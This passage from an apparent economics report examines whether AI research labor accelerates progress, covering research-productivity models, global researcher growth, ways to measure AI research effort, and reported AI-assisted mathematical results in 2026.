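| Davidson and colleagues | Does all software research and 5% of other work | – | – | Trends in AI progress | Infinite growth within six years |

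Differences in assumed research difficulty explain almost none of the gap between the first two rows. The ratio λ/β is 0.31 for MacAskill and Moorhouse and 0.33 for Jones and Tonetti. With Jones and Tonetti's values of λ and β, the decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse simulate would produce roughly 320 years of ordinary progress instead of 280.

Changing σ has a far larger effect. The next table uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ and β, with physical labor and equipment making up 30% of research costs and fixed at today's level. The figures for a σ of 1 or more assume that AI effort grows fivefold a year. The figures for a σ below 1 are upper limits, because they assume unlimited AI researchers from the first day.

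| σ between thinking and physical inputs | Years of ordinary progress in a decade |
|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 280 |
| 1 | 170 |
| 0.8 | at most 84 |
| 0.7 | at most 42 |
| 0.61 | at most 27 |
| 0.5 | at most 19 |
| 0.3 | at most 12 |

At a σ of 0.3, even unlimited AI thinking would barely speed up progress, because the physical inputs would limit almost everything. If those inputs grew by 30% a year, the ceiling would rise from 12 years to about 29.

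But σ matters only while some of the work remains scarce. Jones and Tonetti use the same σ in both of their simulations, yet one produces 2.5% growth in 2075 and the other produces infinite income before 2060. The difference comes entirely from how fast machines improve, and so how soon they take over the remaining tasks. Most of the spread between the published paths therefore comes from the combined assumptions about how long some of the work stays scarce and how much it limits the rest in the meantime.

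Estimates of how fast automation takes over human work differ greatly. In Jones and Tonetti's history, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1.7% a year. At the pace estimated earlier from METR's tests, AI would take over more than 90% of the remaining human work each year. The first estimate covers the whole economy, including manual work, and nearly all of the period it covers came before today's AI systems. The second covers only tasks done on a computer.

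## What happened when China and other countries added millions of researchers?

Between 1994 and 2015, the number of researchers in the OECD, China and Russia nearly doubled, but productivity growth in the leading economies showed no lasting increase. The idea production function predicts a mild slowdown over this period, because the research workforce grew by about 3% a year and holding TFP growth at 1.25% requires 4% annual growth in researchers. The lack of a lasting increase therefore isn't strong evidence that AI labor would fail to speed up progress.

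### How many researchers the world has added

The world had about 12 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2023, up from about 8.5 million in 2015, based on rates per million people from the UN Statistics Division. Eastern and South-Eastern Asia accounted for about half of the increase. The region's share of the world's researchers rose from 37% in 2015 to about 41% in 2023, while the share in Europe and Northern America fell from 46% to about 41%.

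Most of the national figures below come from Eurostat's *R&D personnel* (2026). A dash means that it gives a growth rate but no total.

| Country or region | Researchers | Growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | about 12 million (2023) | 41%, 2015–2023 | 4.4% |
| China | 3.01 million (2023) | more than 100%, 2013–2023 | more than 7% |
| European Union | about 2.2 million (2024) | 47%, 2014–2024 | 4% |
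| United States | – | 38%, 2013–2022 | 3.7% |
| South Korea | – | 52%, 2013–2023 | 4.3% |
| Japan | – | 6%, 2013–2023 | 0.6% |

China had 471,400 researchers in 1991, according to the OECD series in CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*. The number has since risen more than sixfold, or by about 6% a year. But the series is not fully consistent. Before 2000, its business figures covered only large and medium-sized companies, and in 2009 China adopted the standard international definition of a researcher and widened its survey. The OECD withheld several Chinese indicators in March 2023 because spending and personnel figures were inconsistent, and Chinese officials later confirmed errors in the business data.

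The UN Statistics Division reports that worldwide research spending grew by 4.9% a year after inflation between 2015 and 2023. If skilled wages rose about 1% a year faster than prices, effective research effort grew by about 4% a year, close to the growth in headcount. Annual spending rose by roughly $400 billion between 2020 and 2023, and China accounted for $173 billion of that increase, according to *The U.S. lost 20,000 scientific research jobs last year* (Gresser, 2026). *It's Official* (Hourihan) reports from OECD data that China spent $1.03 trillion in 2024 and the United States spent $1.01 trillion.

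Gresser also reports that the number of American scientific research jobs fell from 941,000 to 921,000 during 2025, the first net loss in a decade. This count is narrower than the one in the table.

### What the idea production function predicts

The number of researchers in the OECD, China and Russia combined rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, or 3.1% a year, according to the online appendix by Bloom and colleagues. In OECD countries alone, it rose 3.4-fold from 1981, or about 3.7% a year if that series also ends in 2015. Bloom and colleagues conclude that measured research productivity would fall about as much, or more, if these broader counts replaced American research spending in the calculation.

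With a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, growth of 3.1% a year in research effort can sustain the following TFP growth in the long run:

0.75 × 3.1% / 2.4 = 0.97%

TFP growth would approach that rate slowly. If it was 1.25% in 1994, the function implies it would have fallen to 1.12% by 2015. Technology would then be only about 1.5% less advanced than if growth had stayed at 1.25%.

If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1994 level, TFP growth would have fallen to 0.77% by 2015. In this calculation, the extra researchers prevented most of that decline. This benefit is hard to see in the data because nobody can observe the decline that would have happened without them.

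Other values of λ and β give different predictions for the same 1.9-fold increase. Each row below starts from TFP growth of 1.25% in 1994.

| λ | β | Predicted TFP growth in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.1% |
| 1.33 | 5.4 | 0.9% |

The first row corresponds to Romer's 1990 model, in which research never gets harder. The last row uses Erdil and colleagues' best fit to American data.

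### The productivity record

The United States is a reasonable stand-in for the technological frontier. *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* (Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic, 2023) finds that the United States had the highest overall TFP among the large Western economies it compares, though not in every industry. Ideas also cross borders, so a useful discovery in Shenzhen should eventually help American firms.

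The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the following growth rates for American private business outside farming.

| Period | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% |

These rates are lower than those of Bloom and colleagues because the Bureau treats research and software as capital, which leaves less growth to attribute to TFP. Bloom and colleagues add that contribution back, and doing the same here would raise the 2019–2025 figure by very roughly 0.6 percentage points. It is therefore safer to compare the Bureau's rates across periods than to compare them with 1.25%.

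Growth did not come close to doubling, which is strong evidence against a β of zero. A β of 1 also fits poorly, unless something unrelated to research greatly reduced growth. We can't tell from the record which of the last three rows of the prediction table is right, because they imply that growth fell by between a tenth and a quarter, while measured growth first rose by 0.4 points and then fell by 0.7.

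Fernald and colleagues attribute much of that rise and fall to information technology, which raised TFP growth for only about a decade. Large European economies slowed too, and in France and Britain TFP fell after 2007. The financial crisis is unlikely to be the main cause, because the American slowdown began before it. Some of the slowdown may have little to do with technology. Vollrath, cited in Clancy's OECD review of the research productivity debate, links part of the American slowdown since 2000 to a shift in spending towards services and to workers moving between regions less often.

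The world's research workforce has grown faster since 2015, at 4.4% a year. That is above the 4% threshold, but the function predicts that TFP growth would rise by only about 0.04 percentage points by 2023. American TFP growth rose by ten times that much after 2019, so the extra researchers can explain little of the improvement.

### Was the expansion too small to notice?

Even China's contribution to TFP growth is small compared with ordinary fluctuations in that growth. China has added about 2.5 million researchers since 1991. If all of them stopped work, the world would lose about 21% of its research workforce. With a λ of 0.75, the rate of progress would fall by 16%, lowering TFP growth by 0.2 percentage points, from 1.25% to 1.05%. American TFP growth fell by more than three times as many percentage points between 2024 and 2025 alone, from 1.5% to 0.8%.

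The delay between research and its use makes the effect even harder to find. China added more than half of its current researchers after 2013, so much of their work may not yet have reached products and factories.

The small predicted effect is enough to explain why there was no surge, but it may not be the correct explanation. The added researchers could also have contributed less than the function assumes, because they were catching up with other countries, were less able on average, or worked towards the wrong targets.

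### Catching up and research productivity in China

A Chinese engineer who works out how to make a machine that German firms already sell raises Chinese productivity without advancing the technological frontier. If many of the new researchers did such work, the number of researchers working at the frontier grew by less than 3.1% a year, and the function predicts a slightly larger slowdown.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from company data. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied Bloom and colleagues' analysis of American firms to firms in Germany and China. They started with survey data on 64,902 German firms from 1992 to 2017 and accounts for 3,947 listed Chinese firms from 2001 to 2019, and compared each firm's growth per effective researcher from one decade to the next. Each firm had to appear in two consecutive decades, so the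 final samples were much smaller.

| Measure of growth | Firms | Yearly growth in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, sales | 1,121 | 3.8% | −7.8% |
| Germany, employment | 1,317 | 2.8% | −7.0% |
| Germany, sales per worker | 966 | 1.5% | −2.4% |
| Germany, sales of new products | 230 | 4.9% | −3.7% |
| China, sales | 516 | 21.4% | −27.3% |
| China, employment | 332 | 24.0% | −15.4% |
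| China, sales per worker | 480 | 21.0% | −23.1% |
| China, market value | 601 | 21.2% | −29.3% |

Research productivity fell by an average of 5.2% a year in Germany, almost the same as in the American economy as a whole. In China it fell by 23.8% a year, which would halve it about every three years.

The Chinese figure probably reflects where the firms started more than ideas running out. Only 40% of the listed firms did any research in the first decade, compared with 91% in the second. Early on, a firm could grow quickly by buying foreign machines and hiring cheap labor, with hardly any researchers. Dividing that growth by so few researchers makes each one look very productive. Once the firm builds a proper laboratory, its measured research productivity falls sharply, even if its researchers are as good as before.

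Recent data support this interpretation. Boeing and Hünermund found a decline of only 7.3% a year between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019, and they warn against extrapolating the larger figure. In a later essay for the OECD, they suggest that Chinese firms used to imitate foreign inventions and now do more original work near the frontier.

Chip companies show how much a firm can gain by catching up. According to calculations on the blog Nintil, Intel increased its research spending 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, and its rival AMD only 2.4-fold. Yet from 2016 to 2020, AMD's processors became about six times as fast on one benchmark, while Intel's became 1.5 times as fast. AMD may have benefited from what Intel had already learned, and another company, TSMC, manufactured AMD's chips.

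The results for firms have two further weaknesses, which Boeing and Hünermund acknowledge. A firm can grow by taking customers from a competitor, which adds nothing to the economy. It can also grow by using other firms' discoveries, so a slower spread of knowledge would look like falling research productivity. Their analysis, like the American one, also leaves out every decade in which a firm's output shrank.

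### The quality of the new research

China's researchers may once have been less productive than those in older scientific centers, but citation data suggest the gap has narrowed or closed. In 2019 China overtook the United States in its share of the most-cited 1% of papers, according to an essay in Asia Times. Down To Earth's *China surpasses US in research spending* reports that by 2024 China was 17% ahead of the United States in the Nature Index, which counts papers in selective journals.

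Counts of leading scientists show the same trend. The Star's *China surpasses US in tally of top scientists for the first time* (2025) describes a ranking by Dongbi Data, a company in Shenzhen. China's number of top scientists rose past that of the United States, which fell from 36,599 in 2020 to 31,781 in 2024. The American share of the world total fell from nearly 33% to 27%.

A quality gap is therefore a better explanation for the years before 2015 than for the present. However, the rankings are weak evidence about the pace of progress, because the most-cited 1% always contains 1% of papers, no matter how fast science advances. China's share grew as other countries' shares shrank, and the total would have stayed the same even if Chinese scientists had doubled the speed of discovery. A country that publishes more papers also makes more citations, and many of them may go to researchers in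 the same country.

### Papers and patents as targets

The number of scientific papers published each year rose from 1.1 million in 2000 to 3.6 million in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Science, research and innovation performance of the EU 2024*. By 2022 China published 27% of the total, the European Union 18% and the United States 13%. The total grew about 5.5% a year, faster than the research workforce, so research productivity would have been rising if papers were a good measure of ideas.

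Patents raise the same doubt. Down To Earth reports that Chinese applicants filed about 1.8 million patent applications in 2024, compared with 603,191 from the United States. The two countries spent almost the same amount on research that year, after adjusting for prices, so China filed about three times as many applications per dollar. The simpler explanation is that the average Chinese application describes a smaller advance, as one would expect wherever universities, employers or governments reward the number of filings, though Chinese inventors may be that much more productive.

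Rewarding counts is a problem outside China too. Clancy's review mentions an argument by Bhattacharya and Packalen that scientists everywhere have become less productive because institutions judge them by citations, which discourages work on new and unproven topics. If they are right, some of the decline that economists attribute to β comes from how countries organize research, and reform could reverse it. Adding researchers under the same incentives would produce more papers but little extra progress.

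### Do additional researchers contribute anything?

The most pessimistic explanation is that progress depends on a small number of exceptional people. According to Nintil, this is one of several explanations the blogger Scott Alexander has proposed for why progress has stayed steady while research budgets have risen. Another is that academic institutions have become much worse, but Alexander prefers the explanation that researchers made the easier discoveries first.

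If only exceptional researchers matter, counting everyone overstates the growth in useful effort, and λ for the whole workforce is close to zero. The productivity data can't rule this out. With a λ of zero, TFP growth would have fallen to 0.77% by 2015, as if no researchers had been added, and measured growth was low enough then to be consistent with that. Erdil and colleagues had the same difficulty, finding that measures of research effort often explain progress no better than an equation without them.

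China's experience is some evidence against the elite theory, at least in its strictest form. If China had mostly added ordinary researchers, it should not have gained so many of the world's most-cited ones. A larger and better-funded system seems to find or train more exceptional people. Citations don't show whether their discoveries then raised productivity.

Comparing industries is a better test of whether extra researchers matter than looking at the whole economy, because Chinese research grew more in some industries than in others. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy group, compares company research spending in nine advanced industries, adjusted for the size of each economy. American firms led in eight of them in 2014 but had lost that lead in four by 2024. If extra researchers matter, global progress should have held up better in the industries where Chinese spending rose most,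 but we can't tell from spending figures alone whether it did.

Batteries and solar power would be good places to test whether the additional researchers contributed to technological progress, since Chinese manufacturers lead both industries. The test would have to separate the effects of research from those of larger factories and more experienced workers. Cheaper solar panels alone wouldn't prove that the research helped, because these other changes also lower costs.

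American TFP might not reflect this progress in any case. When an American company buys a better Chinese battery for the same price, statisticians who adjust fully for quality record an increase in the company's capital, not in its TFP. Chinese research could therefore make Americans better off with little effect on the measure that most estimates of β use.

### How an expansion of AI research would differ

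AI labor could grow fast enough to make the effect of extra researchers visible. The human workforce took 21 years to grow 1.9-fold, and the function implies that research difficulty rose somewhat more over that period than the extra effort could offset. If AI supplied 1% of human research effort and grew tenfold a year, it could produce the same increase in about two years. TFP growth would then jump from 1.25% to about 2% if λ is 0.75, but only to about 1.5% if λ is 0.25. This sudden increase would make it much easier to distinguish the effect of duplicated research from that of rising difficulty than the gradual human expansion did, provided that the AI labor was equivalent to human labor.

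AI systems also don't need the long education that limits human research. Boeing and Hünermund attribute much of China's growth in researchers to education reforms, which take years to produce any scientists. When governments spend more on research before the extra scientists exist, part of the money only raises salaries. A chip shortage could similarly raise the price of AI labor, but building a new data center takes about two years, while raising and training a scientist takes decades.

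AI systems can also move between fields more easily than human researchers. A battery chemist can't become an immunologist without years of retraining, so a country's mix of researchers reflects choices that students made long ago. A company can reassign a general-purpose AI system as soon as the new field has work it can do. This could raise the return on AI labor by letting companies move it to the fields where research is most productive. It could also increase duplication if every company sends its systems to the same promising field at once.

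Catching up would be a smaller obstacle for AI in some respects, because a model learns from the published literature of every country, whereas Chinese firms had to build up expertise that foreign competitors already had. But much of that expertise was never published, such as how to run a production line or get a delicate process to work. AI companies also keep their best methods secret from each other, so their systems could spend a lot of time rediscovering what a rival already knows, as many Chinese engineers did.

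China's expansion also included many technicians and other support staff. In 2022, 2.64 million of its 6.35 million research and development staff were researchers, so there were about 1.4 support staff for each researcher. The OECD reports that researchers make up 68% of the staff in its average member country, or about one support worker for every two researchers. If AI supplied the equivalent of the 2.5 million researchers that China has added since 1991, matching these ratios would take between 1.2 million and 3.5 million more support staff. Mathematics and software would need few of them, and AI could do some of the administrative work. Laboratory sciences would still need people or robots to run the experiments.

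## How should research effort be measured when AI does part of the work?

A laboratory that moves a fifth of its budget from people to AI and doubles its output can appear twice as productive as before, or less than half as productive, depending on how economists count the AI work. They have not agreed on a method. The choice has little effect on estimates of β that use data from before the mid-2020s, but it will affect estimates that use later data.

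### Why dividing spending by a wage stops working

Dividing research spending by a skilled wage measures research effort well when most of the money pays for people, or when the prices of the other things laboratories buy rise about as fast as wages. It is less accurate for spending on AI labor, which gets cheaper while wages rise.

Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year and a skilled researcher costs $100,000, so its research effort is 100 researchers. It lets 20 people go, spends the $2 million saved on AI, and then makes progress twice as fast. Its spending and the wage haven't changed, so measured effort is still 100 researchers and research productivity has doubled.

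Another method is to count the AI work directly. At the token prices given earlier, AI labor equal to one researcher-year costs between $1,840 and $18,400. At $5,000 per researcher-year, the laboratory's $2 million buys the work of 400 researchers. Adding the 80 remaining people brings total effort to 480, or 4.8 times what it was. Progress has only doubled, so research productivity has fallen by 58%. At $18,400, the $2 million buys the work of only 109 researchers, and research productivity rises by 6%.

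AI may also distort the wage used to measure research effort. Jones expects people who do the remaining bottleneck tasks to be well paid. If this raised their pay by 10%, measured effort would fall by 9% even if the laboratory did as much research as before.

Whether AI counts as more research effort or as higher productivity is partly an accounting choice. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, define research effort as the number of scientists. In their model, AI makes those scientists more productive at choosing questions, finding ideas, designing experiments and testing. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead add AI researchers to research effort. Either method is consistent on its own, but an estimate of β from one doesn't apply to the other.

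For example, suppose TFP grows at a steady 1.25% a year, while spending divided by wages grows by 4% and a count that includes AI work grows by 20%. If λ is 1, β is 3.2 when calculated from spending and 16 when calculated from the count that includes AI work. An economist who combined the β of 3.2 with the 20% growth would expect TFP growth to approach 6.25% a year, five times the actual rate.

### A separate price index for AI

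One solution is to adjust each part of the budget for its own price. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the rule for AI companies:

growth of research effort = growth of spending − average growth of input prices

The average weights each input by its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, because computing prices fall quickly while wages don't.

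Official statistics are little help so far. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, note that the 2025 international standard for national accounts introduces AI as a distinct asset, but that statisticians still struggle to value it. Brookings' *Counting AI* explains that if better tools make a model twice as useful at the same recorded cost, statistics that rely on a general software price index miss the gain.

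*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows, using 21,024 posted prices, how much the measured fall in AI prices depends on the method. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token of a given model fell by only 7% a year. Adjusted for benchmark performance, prices fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The rates differ because a new model usually costs about as much as the weaker ones it replaces, so the improvement doesn't appear in the price of any one model.

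*Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar result for 21 frontier model releases since March 2023. Launch prices per token fell by 24.5% a year, or by 38.5% after adjusting for capability. Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall is much larger because it tracks the price of the cheapest model that can reach a fixed benchmark score.

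The table applies these rates to a laboratory with a constant budget. The laboratory spends 20% of its budget on AI, and wages rise by 3% a year.

| How the laboratory's spending is adjusted | Yearly fall in AI price | Yearly change in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled wage only | – | −3% |
| Price per token of the same models over time | 7% | −1% |
| Price per token of new frontier models | 24.5% | +3% |
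| Price of new frontier models, adjusted for capability | 38.5% | +8% |
| Price of all models, adjusted for capability | 40% | +8% |
| Price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score | 92% | +63% |

The 63% applies only to a laboratory that keeps doing work an old model could already do and always switches to the cheapest model. The 8% is a better guide for a laboratory that pays for the newest models.

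Even that figure is uncertain, because a price index requires a measure of how much better one model is than another, and benchmarks mainly show which is better. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But under two of the three ways of handling measurement error, the yearly price decline shrank by 0.40 to 0.51 in logarithms, which is nearly as large as the main estimate of 0.51.

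For research, the price of a finished task matters more than the price of a token. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per task has fallen, partly because the token counts for each model come from a single measurement in mid-2026. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tracks the cost of completing a fixed set of projects without counting tokens, and it records a saving only when AI produces acceptable work for less than a person did. Laboratories could do the same with a set of research projects, although repeating a finished project is easier than doing new research.

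A price index cannot capture the gain when a laboratory first buys AI labor, because there is no earlier price to compare with. In the example above, the whole gain from the switch would count as higher productivity, and only later price cuts would count as more effort.

### Six measures of the same laboratory

The next table applies six possible measures to the example laboratory, which had a research effort of 100 before the switch.

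| Measure | Effort after the switch | What it is useful for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 80 | Planning jobs and training | Leaves out AI work entirely |
| Spending divided by a wage | 100 | Comparing the cost of research with the past | Counts cheaper AI as higher productivity |
| Spending with an AI price index | 100, then rising | Estimating what a budget can buy | Depends on the adjustment for quality |
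| Tokens or computing power | 480 | Estimating how much AI work is available | Counts useless output in full |
| Time saved on tasks | 100, if staff save a fifth of their time | Valuing AI as an assistant | Leaves out work people would never have done without AI |
| Human equivalents inferred from output | 200 to 252 | Estimating how many people could have matched the result | Credits AI with every other cause of faster progress |

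The lower figure for human equivalents assumes a λ of 1 and the higher one a λ of 0.75.

Data on headcount and spending are easy to find, but data for the AI measures are mostly missing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research. Such figures could change conclusions about whether λ/β for AI software is above 1, the threshold for unlimited acceleration described earlier.

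Suppose an AI company spends a third of its research budget on people, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest on computing power for experiments, which grows 3.3-fold. These round figures are in line with the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. Research effort then grows about threefold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, λ/β is about 1. But if AI labor takes a tenth of the budget and grows tenfold a year, total effort grows 3.4-fold and λ/β falls to 0.9. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress affects λ/β even more. One estimate puts the yearly gain in efficiency at tenfold, which would raise λ/β to about 2.

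### The circularity of inferring researchers from progress

Working backwards from output has the advantage of requiring no prices or token counts. With λ at 1, the example laboratory needs 200 researchers to progress twice as fast. It employs 80 people, so AI must have supplied the equivalent of the other 120.

The figure of 120 AI researchers cannot explain why progress doubled, because it was chosen to make the equation fit. Suppose the laboratory also bought a better microscope, which alone would have made any research team 1.5 times as productive. The correct number of AI researchers would then be 53, but the calculation would still give 120.

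Over several years, the calculation also requires a value for β. Suppose the number of human researchers stays at ten million for a decade and TFP keeps growing at 1.25% a year. If β is 2.4, AI must have supplied the work of 4.8 million researchers by the end, as calculated earlier, but if β is zero, it need not have supplied any. Both explanations fit the record of progress, so that record isn't enough to determine both how much AI contributed and how much harder research became.

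To avoid circular reasoning, economists need to measure AI's contribution separately from the progress they want to explain. A laboratory could give similar projects to teams with and without AI, calculate how many people the AI replaced, and use that number to predict progress on other projects. If the prediction failed, the conversion from AI to people would be wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues start from AI engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. This method avoids circularity but depends on engineers judging their own productivity correctly.

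### Measuring AI's share of tasks and its cost advantage

Jones, whose model of bottlenecks appears above, proposes measuring AI's contribution task by task in each field. The first step is to list the tasks that lead to a particular result, such as a new drug or a working program. For each task, researchers then calculate AI's cost advantage:

cost advantage = AI's correct results per dollar / people's correct results per dollar

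If AI solves 50 problems for $10 and a person solves 10 for $1,000, AI solves 5 problems per dollar and the person solves 0.01, so AI's cost advantage is 500. AI's share of tasks is the share for which this ratio is above 1. Jones would also run experiments that vary the amount of work done on each task, to measure how much a weak task holds back the rest.

Measuring research effort requires both the task share and the cost advantage because spending alone is a poor guide. Suppose AI is the only machine in a field and does half of the tasks, with an average cost advantage of 100 and σ of 0.5. Jones's formulas imply that AI would receive only 9% of the budget, although research would go 3.3 times as fast as with people alone. If the cost advantage rose to 10,000, AI's share of the budget would fall to 1%, while research would go 3.9 times as fast as with people alone.

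*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to capital. This share rises when AI takes over more tasks, but it can fall when AI gets cheaper or better at tasks it already does, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. The paper also recommends tracking how researchers spend their time, which would help to tell these two changes apart.

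#### From benchmark scores to research tasks

Jones uses PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, as an example of data that could help estimate his measures. In it, AI systems try to replicate 20 machine learning papers, which are divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system in the original study completed 21% of them. The study also measured how well people did and how long people and AI took, so the cost advantage can be estimated for each task.

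The 21% result doesn't show that AI could then do 21% of machine learning research. The graded tasks take a person different amounts of time, and a replication starts after someone has already chosen the question and found a method that works. A person may also need to check every attempt at a task that AI completes only some of the time.

An average score is also a poor guide to how often a system will complete long projects that a single error can ruin. If such projects had 50 steps and errors were independent, a system that got 98% of steps right would complete only 36% of them.

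Agrawal and colleagues are also concerned that benchmarks tend to favor tasks AI can do alone, possibly because it is harder to test how much AI helps a person. A system that is poor at finishing projects but excellent at spotting a scientist's mistakes could get a low score and still add a lot to research. A system could also score well but add little, if the tasks it does well were never holding the field back.

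Jones's proposal is still more informative than a single headcount. It would show, for instance, whether a field needs cheaper AI or AI that can do more kinds of work. But it would require a separate study for each field, and the results would go out of date whenever a much better model appeared.

### Time savings that people feel and time savings on the clock

Scientists' estimates of how much time AI saves them can be wrong even about the direction of the effect, though collecting them is much easier than testing every task. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, using AI on some tasks and not on others. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

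The programmers in the trial estimated that with AI each of them did the work of 1.25 people, but the time they actually took puts the figure at 0.84. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is a poor guide to what AI adds today. It is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, including the ones behind the 9% figure above. If engineers still overestimate how much AI helps them, AI research is further from the 15% threshold than that figure suggests.

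Results from one group of people also don't carry over easily to another. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Peng and colleagues in which programmers worked 55.8% faster with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The least experienced programmers gained the most, whereas METR tested experts on familiar code. In Oettl's model with Agrawal and McHale, better AI raises research productivity more where a larger share of scientists know how to use it. Two laboratories with the same software could therefore need different conversion rates.

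*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes a model by Grafström in which AI reduces some academic work but creates new work, such as checking its output and complying with rules on its use. If AI saves a scientist ten hours a week on writing but adds four hours of checking, the net saving is six hours. In the model, researchers probably end up working more in total, because everyone is expected to produce more once AI is common. This result is theoretical and may not hold where there is less pressure to publish.

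### More papers and better results

In the largest study of scientists' output that Oettl describes, Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.8 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

Each adopter would count as three researchers if we measured research output by papers, or nearly five if we measured it by citations. Both numbers probably overstate what AI contributed because the study, unlike METR's trial, compares people who chose to use AI with people who chose not to. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools and would have published more anyway.

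The extra papers don't seem weaker by the usual standard of citations, since adopters received about 1.6 times as many per paper. But across science as a whole, the range of topics shrank by 4.6%, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less in follow-on research. Oettl suggests that AI may be concentrating attention on established problems.

Such crowding would lower λ in the idea production function. If AI tripled every scientist's effective effort, progress would go 2.3 times as fast with a λ of 0.75, but only 1.7 times as fast if crowding lowered it to 0.5. A study of individual scientists can't detect this loss, because someone who publishes a result slightly before a rival still gets a paper and citations.

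Counting discoveries instead of papers doesn't solve the problem either. Jones gives the example of GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for finding new materials, which proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists knew before. Like AlphaFold's protein shapes, these are predictions, and chemists still have to make each material, test it and find a use for it. Counting only the materials that reach a product would measure progress much better, but it could take a decade or more.

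## Has AI labor changed the pace of progress in any field so far?

AI labor very probably sped up mathematics and AI development in 2026. No comparable change has appeared in drug development, materials or American productivity. Progress sped up roughly where more of the work is reasoning, which makes up nearly all of the work in mathematics but much less in drug development.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

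In November 2026 mathematics gained an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Three results in theoretical computer science came within weeks of it:

- **VP ≠ VNP.** This is an algebraic counterpart of the famous P ≠ NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs.
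- **The matrix multiplication exponent.** Multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.
- **The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.** This concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), an AI research system found the proof on the third day of a run.

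AI can clearly now do work that specialists had failed to do for decades, but how much faster mathematics is moving is less clear, because a burst of solved problems may come from a backlog. Suppose a field has 100 famous open problems, people solve two a year, and a new AI system can solve 30 of them. It might solve all 30 within a year, 15 times the usual rate. The next year, few problems that the system could solve would remain, and the rate would drop again unless the system had improved. Telling a lasting acceleration from a cleared backlog would take several years of results.

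The matrix multiplication exponent is one of the few numerical measures of progress in mathematics. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known exponent from about 2.3755 to 2.3713. At that pace, reaching 2.25 would have taken almost a thousand years. OpenAI published a method that reaches 2.25 in October 2026, and in November it proved that no method can do better, so no further progress is possible on this measure. The exponent ignores constant factors, so it doesn't show how much faster computers could multiply matrices in practice.

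AI may have produced some results only slightly sooner than people would have. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI beat a record related to the twin prime conjecture that a person had just set. People were already making progress on that problem. They had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so AI's contribution there was probably much larger.

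Two companies also proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day. The second proof is a useful check on the first but adds no new theorem. If AI companies all work on the same famous problems, they duplicate much of each other's work and λ is low, at least for that kind of mathematics.

#### The race for high-rank curves

A search for unusual elliptic curves shows both the speed of AI labor and a limit on it. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* reports that the last advance by people alone took 18 years, and that Anthropic's Claude then found curves of rank 30 and 31. *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, by Bischoff, reports that Claude needed only days. In October 2026 the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with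 a curve of rank at least 32, which theHigherGeometer (2026) posted online.

The record therefore rose by three in about three months, after rising by one in 18 years. More labor produced better examples quickly because the searches could use a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Faster searching has not settled whether ranks have an upper limit, and no comparable method exists for answering that question. An article in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column presents the race as an example of AI's current limits.

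The number of AI researchers is a poor way to describe results like these. A three-day run is a small amount of labor, and a thousand additional mathematicians of ordinary ability might never have found the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The main change in 2026 was that the best models became more capable.

### AI development at Anthropic

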